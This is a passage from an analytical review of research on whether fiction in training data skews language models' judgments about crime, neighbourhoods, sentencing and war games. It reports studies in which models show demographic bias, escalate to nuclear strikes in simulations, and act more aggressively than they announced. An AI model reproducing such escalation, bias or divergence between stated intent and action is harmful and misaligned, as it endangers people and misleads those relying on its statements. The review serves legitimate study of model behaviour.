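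Each figure comes from only 50 completions. Llama's overall rise, from 11 completions to 24, is probably too large to be chance if considered alone. Chance could easily explain its jump from 13 to 19 in the 2000s, and could also account for the changes between the first and last decades in the other two models.

It is also unclear what Llama learned, because newer novels may simply have made it mention Islam more often, whatever the person in the prompt had done. Another of the researchers' prompts asked about the religion of volunteers who give food to the needy. Llama named Muslims in 16 percent of completions with 1950s novels and 42 percent with 2010s novels, almost the same rise as for the monument prompt. Gemini named Muslims more often as volunteers than as vandals, averaging 38 percent against 29 percent.

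The results for a prompt about credit card fraud look much more like a learned stereotype. Llama named no Muslims after training on 1950s novels, but 72 percent of its culprits were Muslim after training on novels from the 2000s, and 40 percent after novels from the 2010s. Gemini, however, trained on the same books and never named Muslims in more than 4 percent of completions. If the novels were the main cause, as the paper concludes, the two models should not have differed so much.

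Llama also referred to Islam less often after training on novels than before, averaged over all the decades and all the prompts about religion. The novels therefore didn't introduce the association, although novels from different decades may have weakened it by different amounts. Police statistics don't generally record the religion of vandals, so no official figure shows which version of the model was more accurate.

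#### Training and testing with the same instruction

The training format makes all of these results harder to interpret. Each training example consisted of the instruction "Complete the sentence:" and the start of a passage from a novel, and the correct response was the novel's own continuation. The researchers then put the same instruction in front of every test prompt. A model could have learned to write in the style of a bestseller whenever it saw those three words, in which case the instruction itself would make the model draw more on fiction, even when the rest of the prompt sounded like news.

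Some of the replies fit this explanation. One prompt, also written like a news report, asked for the race of a suspect in a mass shooting. After training on 1950s novels, Gemini once replied that the suspect was Martian and that several Martian witnesses had seen Martians fleeing. After training on 1980s novels, it once attributed the attack to a thousand six-legged visitors from space. These models were very likely writing fiction in response to a prompt that looked factual, not expressing a belief they had picked up from the novels. The researchers had also set Gemini to choose its words more randomly than the other two models, which makes strange replies more common.

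The experiment did not compare fiction with nonfiction. Newspapers also changed between the 1950s and the 2010s, and a model trained on them might have shown the same trends. Researchers could train one copy of a model on novels from a decade and another on an equal amount of news from the same years, then test both with a different instruction from the one used in training. If only the copy trained on novels changed its answers about suspects, that would be much better evidence that fiction had an effect.

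The BookPAGE models had finished post-training before they trained on the novels, the order that did the most damage in the experiments by Nutter and colleagues. The models' answers may therefore show a larger effect than novels would have in an ordinary pretraining corpus.

### Tracing answers back to training text

In each of these experiments, researchers changed the training text and then looked for a change in the model. Researchers can also start with something a model wrote and search for the training passages that contributed to it. In principle, this could show, without training a second model, whether a prediction about a trial came from novels, newspapers or court reports.

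One method uses influence functions, which estimate how much more probable an output would have become if a particular passage had counted slightly more in training. In simplified form,

influence(passage, output) ≈ ∇log P(output) · H⁻¹ · ∇log P(passage)

Each ∇ term is a gradient, which describes how to change the model's parameters to make a text more probable. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. The result is large when the changes that make the passage more probable also make the output more probable.

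*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to models of several sizes. One test text mentioned the band Nickelback and the toy ball-in-a-cup. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 50 most influential passages all contained such keywords but had no deeper connection with the text. For the largest model, the top 50 included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures and cartoon characters.

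This is direct evidence that invented writing can be among the strongest influences on a text a model writes. But satire and parody are not novels, and the influence may have been on tone, as one would expect if the test text was itself a joke. The result for larger models still matters for research on fiction, because if influence follows meaning more than shared words, a thriller could affect a prediction about a court case even if they shared almost no vocabulary.

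Such an influence would be easy to miss. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reports that gradient-based methods need so much computing that researchers seldom apply them to a whole pretraining corpus, and its review of the field found only one study that had. Grosse and colleagues narrowed the search by first selecting passages that shared distinctive words with the text they were tracing. For a question about how burglary cases end, this filter would tend to select news and legal guides about burglary and pass over a novel in which a poisoner confesses on the witness stand.

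Newer tools are faster or more precise, but none does everything a study of fiction would need. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches trillions of words of training text for word-for-word matches with a model's output. If a model copied a courtroom confession from a novel, this search could find the novel. But a model that has learned from thousands of stories to expect a confession will usually describe it in new words, leaving no long match. Short matches are ambiguous because a phrase such as "broke down in tears" appears in both novels and news.

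*Prototype Language Models* (2026) instead builds the tracing into the model. Each predicted word comes with a set of learned reference points and a measure of how much each contributed to the choice. The method works at the level of single words and does not yet trace to whole documents. A researcher could therefore learn which reference points favoured the word "jury", but would still have to find out whether those points came from fiction.

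*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) is one of the few tracing studies to use literature. The researchers trained one small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and another on 2 million tokens from Project Gutenberg. To trace a generated text, they trained the model ten small steps towards that text and ten steps away from it. They used the Wikipedia model to trace facts and the Gutenberg model to trace style. This is a sensible way to test the method, but it assumes a division between factual and literary influence, so it could not show whether a model had taken a factual expectation from a novel.

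Tracing a model's answer to a training document is difficult even when the answer has a known source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued pretraining nine models on a corpus called FakeWiki, asked them questions, and tried to find the document that best supported each answer. The strongest existing search method ranked the right document in its top ten 37.3 percent of the time, and a ranking system they trained for the task raised this to 52.2 percent. They stress the need to distinguish documents that support an answer from those that only resemble it in topic or wording.

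An exaggerated trial rate would be harder still, because no single document would support it. Thousands of novels might each move the prediction by a tiny amount, and none would stand out in a list of the top fifty passages. Researchers would do better to add up the influence of each kind of text. For a question about how a case ends, they could calculate

effect of fiction = Σ [influence(passage, "trial") − influence(passage, "plea")]

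where the sum runs over every fictional passage in the corpus, or over a large random sample of them. A positive total would mean that fiction pushes the model towards predicting a trial. The same sum for newspapers and for court records would show which kind of text pushes hardest, and dividing each by its number of words would separate the effect of a kind of text from its volume.

Wettig and colleagues have already labeled creative writing in a large open corpus, which would give researchers a starting point for the sorting. The main weakness is that influence functions estimate the effect of small changes, and removing all the fiction from a corpus is a large change. Researchers would still have to train at least one small model without fiction to check whether the summed influence estimates predicted its answers correctly.

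## Model judgments of crime, police and courts compared with official records

Few researchers can afford to train a large model without fiction, but they can ask an existing model about crime and compare its answers with official records. None of the studies that do this separates fiction from the other likely influences, which are news, official documents, social stereotypes and post-training. Some results still make fiction a less likely explanation, because the models' answers match the records or contain mistakes that stories wouldn't encourage.

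### Safety ratings for real neighbourhoods

In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 77 areas of Chicago and 109 neighbourhoods of Los Angeles. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). The prompts identified neighbourhoods by name, by latitude and longitude, or by both. The researchers compared the ratings with police records of violent crime per 1,000 residents and with census data.

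When the prompt gave only coordinates, most models rated every neighbourhood about the same. GPT-4o was the main exception. When the prompt gave names, the ratings followed the crime figures fairly well. In Chicago, the rank correlation between a model's ratings and the violent-crime rate ranged from −0.38 for a small Qwen model to −0.80 for GPT-4o. A correlation of −1 would mean the model had put the areas in exactly the right order. In Los Angeles, the correlations for the same two models were −0.12 and −0.73.

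This matches the record, at least for the larger models, but a rank correlation measures only the order of the neighbourhoods. A model that overestimated violence tenfold in every neighbourhood could still have a correlation of −1. The study therefore can't show whether models overestimate crime in general, which is the error that fiction would most obviously cause.

The names also conveyed information besides crime rates. To separate the two, Nguyen and Lin paired Los Angeles neighbourhoods that had similar violent-crime rates, one at least 50 percent Hispanic and the other at most 25 percent. An algorithm chose pairs to minimise the total difference in crime rates, and the researchers discarded any pair whose rates differed by more than half a standard deviation, which left 28 pairs.

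On average, all seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood in a pair as less safe, even though the two had similar crime levels. The gap ranged from 0.18 points for the smallest Llama to 2.30 points for DeepSeek V4. It disappeared for every model except GPT-4o when coordinates replaced the neighbourhood names.

The neighbourhoods in each pair differ in income as well as ethnic makeup, so the researchers also ran a regression that adjusts for both crime and income. All seven models still rated Hispanic neighbourhoods lower. For two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate and income, GPT-4o-mini rated one that was 78 percent Hispanic 1.14 points lower than one that was 11 percent Hispanic. The Chicago data were inconclusive because the city's violent-crime rate and share of Black residents rise together so closely that only eight usable pairs existed.

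Police records have their own bias, because officers record offences such as trespassing mainly where they patrol, but learn of nearly every homicide. Nguyen and Lin therefore checked which kind of crime the ratings followed. In Los Angeles, where the two rates are almost unrelated, all seven models gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more homicides once the researchers held patrol-driven offences constant. When they held homicides constant instead, they did not find lower ratings for neighbourhoods with more patrol-driven offences, although the city's data contains few of these offences.

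The researchers take this as evidence that the models' caution follows violence rather than policing. It is weaker evidence of where the models learned that caution, because reporters and novelists also write far more about murder than about trespassing. A model could show the same pattern whether it had learned about a neighbourhood from homicide tables, local news or thrillers.

Novels still seem the least likely source for most of these ratings. Few stories probably name most of the 109 neighbourhoods, even though many films are set in Los Angeles, whereas local news, property listings and online forums name them often. Nguyen and Lin counted how often each name appears in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and adjusting for this count didn't shrink the demographic effect. Their count combined every kind of text, but someone could count the names separately in fiction and in news, then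 see which count better predicts the neighbourhoods where models overestimate the danger.

In other tests, run only on GPT-4o-mini, the researchers moved neighbourhood names to the wrong city, asking, for example, about Englewood, a Chicago area, as if it were in Los Angeles. The ratings stayed in nearly the same order, which shows how strongly the model associates a reputation with a name. The researchers also put each neighbourhood's actual crime ranking in the prompt. The correlation between the name's effect and the share of Black residents in Chicago then weakened from −0.50 to −0.33, but the correlation with the share of Hispanic residents in Los Angeles strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68. Giving a model the official figure may therefore do little to correct an association it has already learned, whatever kind of text the association came from.

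### Responses to everyday conflict

Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, studied what models expect people to do when someone provokes them. They used the Violent Behavior Vignette Questionnaire, ten short conflict scenarios that psychologists developed from interviews with offenders and other people in Canada. They gave each model 1,080 prompts, each telling it to answer as a person of a given race and age from a given American county.

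The researchers collected answers in three ways. When models had to choose from ten options, running from "Ignore it" to "Hit, punch, kick, or tackle him", every model chose the most passive options for every conflict and every persona. When models wrote their own answers, the replies were often polite and peaceful. Finally, the researchers calculated whether each model assigned the highest probability to prewritten answers that were passive, non-violent or violent. GPT-4o-mini doesn't provide the necessary probabilities, so the researchers used a Llama model instead for this test.

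| Model | Passive answer most probable | Non-violent answer most probable | Violent answer most probable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 48% | 15% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 24% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 13% | 10% | 77% |

Myers and Gao conclude that the models camouflage violent tendencies. A simpler reading is that the models' choices and their probabilities measure different things. Post-training teaches assistants not to endorse violence, which would explain why their choices were uniformly passive. The probabilities are closer to predictions about text, and a written account of two men confronting each other in a car park probably tends to continue with one punching the other.

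That reading would fit an influence from fiction, but news reports have the same bias towards quarrels that end in blows. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so some of the violent answers may have scored well because of their phrasing. Comparing each answer's probability after a conflict with its probability after a neutral opening would help remove this effect.

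The study compares the models with research finding that adolescents are more prone to violence than adults, but not with how real people answered the questionnaire. The models instead gave violent answers a lower probability for 15-year-olds than for people of 25 or 35. Myers and Gao suggest that the models responded cautiously in case a real teenager was asking, which would make this an effect of post-training. But when the researchers left out GPT-4o's paraphrases and used only the human-written answers, the Qwen models showed the expected pattern. Because the age effect can change direction with the wording, it is poor evidence for post-training or any other source.

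### Advice to call the police

Home security footage provides a more practical test, because companies may want models to monitor it. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet still frames from 928 doorbell videos that Amazon Ring customers had shared online. For each video, they asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police.

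Human viewers had labelled 39.4 percent of the videos as showing a theft or a break-in. None of Gemini's answers said that a crime was happening, compared with 0.5 percent of GPT-4's and about 12 percent of Claude's. If training on thrillers had made the models expect burglary, they should have reported crime too often.

The models recommended calling the police far more often. For videos in which the human viewers saw no crime, GPT-4 did so 11.9 percent of the time, Gemini 38.5 percent and Claude 43.0 percent. One video showed a person waiting at a front door. GPT-4 answered one prompt by saying that no crime was taking place, but answered the other by recommending a call to the police about possible mail theft.

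Post-training could explain both parts of this result. An assistant trained to avoid accusing strangers of crimes, but also to err on the side of caution, would answer "no" or "it depends" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The prompt may have added to the effect by describing "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". Fiction might have contributed some of the phrases in Gemini's explanations, such as "casing the property" and "could contain burglary tools". These phrases were more typical of its answers about neighbourhoods where most residents weren't white. But people also write this way in police reports and on neighbourhood watch apps, including the one that supplied the videos.

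There is no official figure for how often people should call the police about a stranger at the door, so the study can more easily show that the models are inconsistent than that they are wrong. The models it tested are also old. GPT-4 refused to answer about four fifths of the police questions, and the percentages above exclude those refusals.

### Simulated theft and assault

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, came closer to asking models for crime rates. They created 10,000 simulated people whose ages, incomes, religions and other traits followed the national statistics of four unnamed countries, two developed (A and B) and two developing (C and D). A language model then placed each person in a tempting situation and chose one of three actions for them, two legal and one criminal. The theft scenario was shoplifting from a luxury store, and the assault scenario was an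 attack with a bottle in a bar. The table shows the number of simulated people per 1,000 for whom the model chose the crime, beside the number of recorded crimes per 1,000 residents.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Theft, recorded | 13.5 | 15.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Theft, Qwen 2.5 72B | 11.6 | 17.9 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Theft, Llama 3.3 70B | 10.3 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 24.1 |
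| Assault, recorded | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Assault, Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 21.7 |
| Assault, Llama 3.3 70B | 119.9 | 71.3 | 362.4 | 410.0 |

Qwen's figures are very close to the official records in three of the four countries. Llama's theft figures are also close in the two developed countries, but its assault rate for Country A is 46 times the recorded one. Wang and colleagues describe Llama's estimates as reasonable for most countries, which seems inconsistent with its assault figures. They attribute the high rates in developing countries to unreported crime. That might explain Qwen's theft rate in Country D, but it is unlikely to explain a result in which 41 percent of people attack someone with a bottle.

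Fiction may have caused Llama's error, but there are other possible explanations. A bar fight with a broken bottle is a stock scene in films, unlike shoplifting, and Meta used pirated books to help train Llama 3. But Alibaba hasn't published the composition of Qwen's corpus, so nobody outside the company can check whether Qwen trained on less fiction. Qwen's post-training could instead have made it less likely to choose a violent option. Llama's assault rates were also much higher in the two developing countries, which suggests a stereotype about poor countries in addition to anything it had learned about bars.

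The close matches are also hard to interpret. Recorded assaults per resident depend on how often people get into bar quarrels and how they behave in them, but every simulated person was already in a quarrel. The share of people in a quarrel who would reach for a bottle should therefore differ from the recorded rate, and nobody knows the true share. Qwen's agreement with the recorded rate to within a fraction of a person per 1,000 may be partly luck.

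### Sentences and dialect

Researchers can compare prison sentences more directly because courts record them. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models the facts of criminal cases from 1,100 Chinese court documents and asked for a prison term. The models' terms differed from the courts' by almost 65 months on average, and the average percentage error was 219 percent. The paper concludes that models are generally several times harsher than the courts.

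The two averages support only a weaker claim, because both ignore whether the model's sentences were too long or too short. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100 percent, so an average error of 219 percent means that some sentences were far too long. But much of that average could come from minor cases. If a court imposed six months and the model chose thirty months, the error is 400 percent, although the difference is only two years.

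Models could have learned this severity from crime stories in which villains get what they deserve, but they could also have learned it from news coverage, which favours serious cases with long sentences, or from criminal codes, which print the maximum penalty for each offence. The study gives better evidence of where the models' biases come from. Hu and colleagues changed one detail of a case at a time, such as the defendant's sex, and checked whether the sentence changed. Where sex made a difference, models were generally more lenient towards women, as real courts are. They also tended to be harsher on people with a rural household registration, which matches earlier research on Chinese courts. Models with more accurate sentences had stronger biases, so the accuracy and the biases may both come partly from court documents.

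The models also responded to details that Chinese court documents normally leave out, such as a person's sexual orientation, so some biases must have come from sources other than those documents. Novels, news and social media all discuss sexual orientation, and the experiment gives no reason to think one of them is a more likely source than the others.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that language models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English, and to sentence them to death, than speakers of standard American English. The result held across different prompts and model versions, and the prejudice was generally weaker in smaller models. How someone speaks is not evidence of guilt, so this is an error whatever the official conviction rate is. Models could have learned the association from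 crime dramas, news reports or stereotypes that people express online.

In the death-penalty results, the models tended to choose death more often for women than for men, whichever dialect the prompt used. None of these sources explains that very well. American courts sentence very few women to death, and fiction isn't an obvious explanation either, since the models that Madhusudan and colleagues trained on bestsellers nearly always made the murderer a man. The wording of the prompts may have affected the predicted sentences as much as anything the models had learned about courts.

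### Models as judges

In a courtroom drama, a defendant's remorse often matters more than a technical point of law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested how much remorse affects models' decisions. They repeated an earlier experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. Some judges read about a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation, and others read about a defiant one who mocked the tribunal, although the defendant's character was legally irrelevant. The precedent also varied, supporting the conviction in some versions and favouring reversal in others.

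The judges gave little weight to the precedent and were more lenient towards the remorseful defendant. GPT-4o, which decided each of the four versions 25 times, followed the precedent much more closely and was not detectably more lenient towards him. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 91 percent of the time for law students and 40 percent for the judges.

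GPT-4o couldn't process the full trial judgment, so it worked partly from summaries, which may have left out some of the details that evoke sympathy. Among newer models that could process the full documents, Gemini 3 Pro's decisions didn't depend on the defendant's character, while Llama 4 Scout's favoured the sympathetic defendant. In 12 of 14 repetitions with different models and settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

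*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports a second experiment, which used a more ordinary case. A passenger was badly injured in a car accident, and the court had to decide which state's law applied. Kansas law would cap her compensation for pain and similar losses at $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The 61 federal judges who decided the same case were right 52 percent of the time. They applied the cap in 31 percent of cases, although the law required it in 46 percent. One of the legal tests gave judges some discretion, so not every departure from the law was clearly a mistake.

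When a legal cap would deny a badly hurt passenger most of her compensation, the human judges leaned towards avoiding it, which would be the satisfying ending in a legal drama. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the law required it. This is some of the best available evidence against the idea that models decide cases the way fiction does.

Posner and Saran think models learned the "official story" of judging, in which judges apply clear rules and have little discretion. Judges describe their work this way in their opinions, and school civics courses repeat it. If they are right, official and educational text was the main influence. Post-training could also explain the result, since developers train recent models heavily on problems with definite answers. The older GPT-4o tended to avoid the damages cap, as the judges did. Both models presumably learned from the same kind of text, so newer training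 methods are a more likely explanation for the difference.

A model that decides cases correctly may still predict court decisions badly. GPT-5, for example, would give a plaintiff bad advice if it assumed that real judges follow the law as closely as it does. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction in the war crimes case. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. Posner and Saran suggest that it relied on the high rate at which appeal courts uphold decisions. If so, GPT-4o applied a real base rate too rigidly and ignored the details of the case, but it showed no preference for a dramatic reversal.

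### Models as jurors

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views in 500 invented American cases. They decided each case with and without an emotional statement by the defendant. The verdict stayed the same 68 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made the average verdict slightly harsher.

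A model that had learned about trials from films should have found these speeches more persuasive. Wu compares the result with studies of people, including one in which 66 to 75 percent of jurors kept their first impression of a case. The comparison is loose, because jurors can keep or change a first impression for many reasons besides a defendant's speech. GPT-5.4 also wrote the cases and the speeches, and the speeches may not have been very moving. Since no real jury heard these cases, the experiment can't show whether the models convict too often.

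### Estimates that researchers have yet to collect

The most direct test would be to ask current models what share of murders the police solve, what share of defendants plead guilty and how people die. No published study appears to have done this systematically with models from 2025 or 2026.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* comes nearest to this comparison, because FBI arrest statistics are one of its ten sources of questions. But its crime questions only cover the sex and race of people arrested, so a model could answer them all correctly and still estimate that the police solve 95 percent of murders. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* also found that extra reasoning did not consistently improve models' estimates of population statistics, so researchers who ask about crime shouldn't assume that a model will correct a bad estimate by reasoning for longer.

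This gap matters because some of the best tests for separating the influence of fiction from that of news, such as comparing the murder clearance rates a model gives for Germany and the United States, depend on these estimates. Causes of death could provide another test. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared deaths in films with American mortality statistics and found that films greatly exaggerate how often people die by suicide and, to a lesser degree, in accidents. Films also overrepresent women in both kinds of death. A model that overestimated women's share of suicides might have learned this from films, but researchers would first need to check that newspapers don't distort it in the same way.

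Even a clear error about trials wouldn't show that a model had learned it from fiction, because nonfiction contains the same error. The introduction to Wu's research paper on juries states that in common-law countries "a jury is used in most criminal cases", but guilty pleas settle the great majority of American criminal cases without one. A model could therefore learn the error from academic writing without training on any legal thrillers.

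### Case files and short scenes

The evidence against fiction having an effect comes mostly from prompts that look nothing like fiction. Posner and Saran gave their models statutes, briefs and precedents, and the trial judgment in the war crimes case alone ran to about 164,000 words. Under the mixture formula, fiction should have almost no influence on a model's answer to such a prompt. The experiments therefore rule out the hypothesis that stories distort a model's judgment whatever the prompt looks like, but stories might still distort it when the prompt is short or reads like a scene.

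The most violent results came from prompts that described scenes. Llama's extreme assault rates followed a bar scene, and the high probabilities for violent answers followed short accounts of people provoking each other. Fiction would produce this pattern if it influenced responses to scenes more than responses to documents. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different models and asked about different things, and Qwen gave realistic assault rates for three countries after the same bar scene.

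A researcher could test whether fiction shapes these judgments by presenting the same facts in different styles, starting with fifty closed burglary cases. Each case would appear as an entry in a court's case list, a short news report and the opening of a scene, with the same charge, evidence and criminal record. The model would then generate an outcome many times for each version. If trials were more common in both the news report and the scene than in the court entry, either news or fiction could be responsible. Fiction would be the much more likely source if witnesses confessed on the stand in the scene but not in the news report.

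## Model behaviour in negotiation and simulated war

War games give models long scenes to play, and these scenes resemble thrillers. Most have rival leaders, threats and secret plans, and some have a deadline. Thriller writers need bluffs, betrayals and a climax, because a crisis that diplomats settle quickly makes a poor plot. If a model treats a simulated crisis as a story and so draws heavily on fiction, it is likely to expect bad faith from the other side and to escalate more than experienced people would.

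It is less clear that such a model would start a nuclear war. In many thrillers about nuclear weapons, someone stops the countdown in the last few seconds, although nobody seems to have counted how many. A model that followed these plots would often threaten to launch but seldom do so.

### The first war games between models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Every day the copies exchanged messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs for each of three openings: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral opening with no incident.

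The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, even after the neutral opening, and GPT-3.5's average daily score rose from about 10 to 26. But extreme violence was rare in the four post-trained models. After the neutral opening, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered one under any opening.

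The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had only been through pretraining, and 7.1 percent of its actions after the neutral opening were nuclear attacks. Any influence from novels and films would enter mainly during pretraining, so it should be easiest to see in this model. In its written reasoning, the model once recited the opening text of *Star Wars*, but then proposed peace talks. Another time it addressed Morpheus, a character in *The Matrix*, but then called for arbitration. It wrote "We have it! Let's use it." before one of its nuclear attacks. These are only anecdotes, and the paper warns that such reasoning probably doesn't explain the model's choices.

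Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models learned to escalate from research on international relations, which was probably in their training data. Scholars in that field write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate. Nobody has tested this alternative to the fiction explanation. The researchers also cite studies of older war games in which heavy computer automation made nuclear use more likely. Those programs had not learned from any text, so a player can escalate without having absorbed stories. One proposed reason for their escalation is that they did not account for the human suffering war causes.

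In a further test, the researchers told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 that the game was a simulation with no effect on human lives. The models' average escalation scores did not change significantly, and GPT-3.5 may have chosen fewer severe actions. Being told this should have made the models more violent if they treated an invented crisis as a reason to act dramatically.

### Models and human experts

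Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same simulated crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. In it, American warships face many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team advises the president, then plans a response after an AI-enabled weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon for automated targeting.

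The models normally wrote out a discussion between six team members before deciding. When they skipped the discussion, their choices were less aggressive. This could be an effect of storytelling, because dialogue turns a list of options into a scene. But the dialogue brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, and only GPT-4o tended to exceed it.

The dialogue was also undramatic. The characters made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss their options. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern "farcical harmony". Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions.

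### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

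The results look a lot like what the story hypothesis predicts. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions on the list. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but at middle levels its actions went further than announced 70 percent of the time.

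GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. One game without a deadline, between two copies of GPT-5.2, had nothing resembling a climax. Neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory.

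Some of the escalation came from the simulation's rules. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one and did not tell the opponent that this was an accident. These accidents only made actions more severe, so models sometimes had to respond to aggression that their opponent had not chosen. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, the simulation had replaced a less extreme action that the model chose. A critique titled *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions the design and interpretation of this rule.

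Payne offers several explanations. Models may have learned from Cold War strategists, who wrote extensively about tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Models also lack the fear that restrained human leaders in 1962. He attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to post-training, which he thinks sets a high threshold for escalation that the model can still cross under a deadline. None of his explanations involves thrillers. League and Dawson (2026) later ran their own game, in which two nuclear-armed countries dispute a border. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, treats the cause of escalation as unknown.

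*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a much drier scenario. The prompt describes an academic game theory simulation between two countries, Alpha and Beta, and lists the rules. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model chooses only Alpha's final move. Beta has no nuclear weapons, so a launch guarantees victory without retaliation. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, but there is no mention of civilians or ethics.

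Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition, so a model evidently doesn't need colourful characters or suspenseful prose to recommend a nuclear strike. Rules that reward a launch and leave out the harm to people may be enough, although this scenario also had a final round and a history of rising tension. Claude Sonnet's English reasoning often called the launch a "dominant strategy", which sounds more like game theory than fiction.

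Touchent also translated the prompt into other languages. The table shows how often four of the models launched, as a percentage of runs, when Alpha was losing, level or already winning.

| Model | Losing, English | Losing, Japanese | Level, English | Level, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 90 | 93 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
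| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. When Alpha was winning and the prompt was in English, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs if instructed to reason in English, but in 37 percent if instructed to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries the memory of nuclear trauma, through films and comics such as *Godzilla* and *Barefoot Gen* as well as through schools, commemorations and politics.

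If that is right, fiction can make a model less willing to launch. But French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches from 40 percent to zero when Alpha was winning, and French has no comparable tradition of stories about surviving atomic bombs. The Japanese word for "Hiroshima" appeared only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning from all the models. The experiment shows that language clearly affected some models, but it provides only weak evidence that stories caused the effect.

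Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on single decisions. In each of the 76 crisis scenarios, a real country is the decision-maker and has five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of responses but threatened it in 8 to 22 percent. This is close to what a model would do if it had learned from thrillers in which nuclear weapons are threatened but never used, but it is also close to how nuclear powers have behaved since 1945.

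Nuclear weapons were used in under 2 percent of responses but in 95 percent of Payne's games, and the length of his games could account for a good part of the difference. They averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the difference could come from the models, the rules or the way each crisis unfolded.

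### Bargaining and cooperation

Bargaining experiments fit the story hypothesis less well. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other. Warmth was crucial to success. Dominance helped negotiators claim more value within a deal but had no significant effect on other outcomes. If models had learned from drama that a friendly negotiator is probably hiding something, warmth should have worked badly. It may have worked well because post-training rewards courtesy, or because friendly negotiations are common in ordinary text about business.

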